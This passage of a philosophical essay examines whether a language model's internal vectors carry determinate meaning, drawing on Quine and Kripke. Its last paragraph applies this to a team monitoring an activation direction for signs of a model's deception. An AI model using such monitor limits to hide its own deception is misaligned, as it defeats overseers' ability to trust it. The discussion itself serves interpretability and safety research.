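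The example is a good argument against the claim that weights alone fix meaning. It is weaker support for the conclusion that the output means nothing, since the model's actual history could still give it a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that implicit beliefs represent things by systematically corresponding to them, and that a model's vectors correspond only to tokens. But tokens also correlate with the things people write about, even if only through those people's words.

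### Stable, precise and determinate

Williams and colleagues note that researchers use "feature" both for a component of a model and for a property of its input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. They recommend distinguishing the vehicle, which is the internal state that carries content, from the content itself. Stability and numerical precision are properties of the vehicle, whereas determinacy is a property of the content.

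The token embedding for "bat" is perfectly stable and exact to several decimal places, but it doesn't determine whether the word means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Conversely, the contextual vector for "seven" may change from sentence to sentence and still represent the same number.

Determinate content needn't be precise. "A few dozen people" gives no exact number, but it is clearly about people and not cars. Lässig makes a similar point about vision. Someone may see only that something is at the edge of her view, and her brain state can represent exactly that.

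### What complete evidence would leave open

Even if researchers knew what activates a state and what effects it has in every possible prompt, they could rule out many interpretations of it, but not all.

| Rival interpretations | Would complete functional evidence decide? | What else could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves or snow | Yes, because they predict different responses | – |
| Addition, or the function the model actually computes | No, because the outputs are the same on both descriptions | A standard for mistakes |
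| What is true, or what people usually write | Partly, because the two differ on popular errors | The state's function or history |
| Rabbits or rabbit parts, with other words reinterpreted to match | No | Naturalness, perhaps |
| Paris or Rome, with relations reinterpreted to match | No | Causal history or naturalness |

A defender of fixed meaning could accept a coarser content, such as "something about rabbits". Rabbits, stages of rabbits and rabbit parts all fit this description, so there would be no need to choose between Quine's three candidates. The content could still be determinate, because "something about hares" would be wrong. This would satisfy premise 5 as it stands, but it wouldn't support the conclusion that the weights fix the content. Permuting the referents could still make the state about something else, and the weights alone can't rule that out.

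Coarse content is enough for many practical purposes. The rival interpretations of "rabbit" and "Paris" make whole sentences true in the same situations, so if the reference of "rabbit" is indeterminate, that doesn't matter to someone who asks a model whether there is a rabbit in the garden.

Kripke's problem is different, because plus and quus give different answers to the next sum. "Something like addition" describes both, so an accountant who knew only that much couldn't tell whether to trust the total. A monitoring team would have the same trouble with a direction that meant only "something about falsehood". The direction might be active when the model represents its own statement as false, when a user accuses someone of lying, or when a character in a story denies the obvious. The team needs to know which, because only the first would be a sign of deception.
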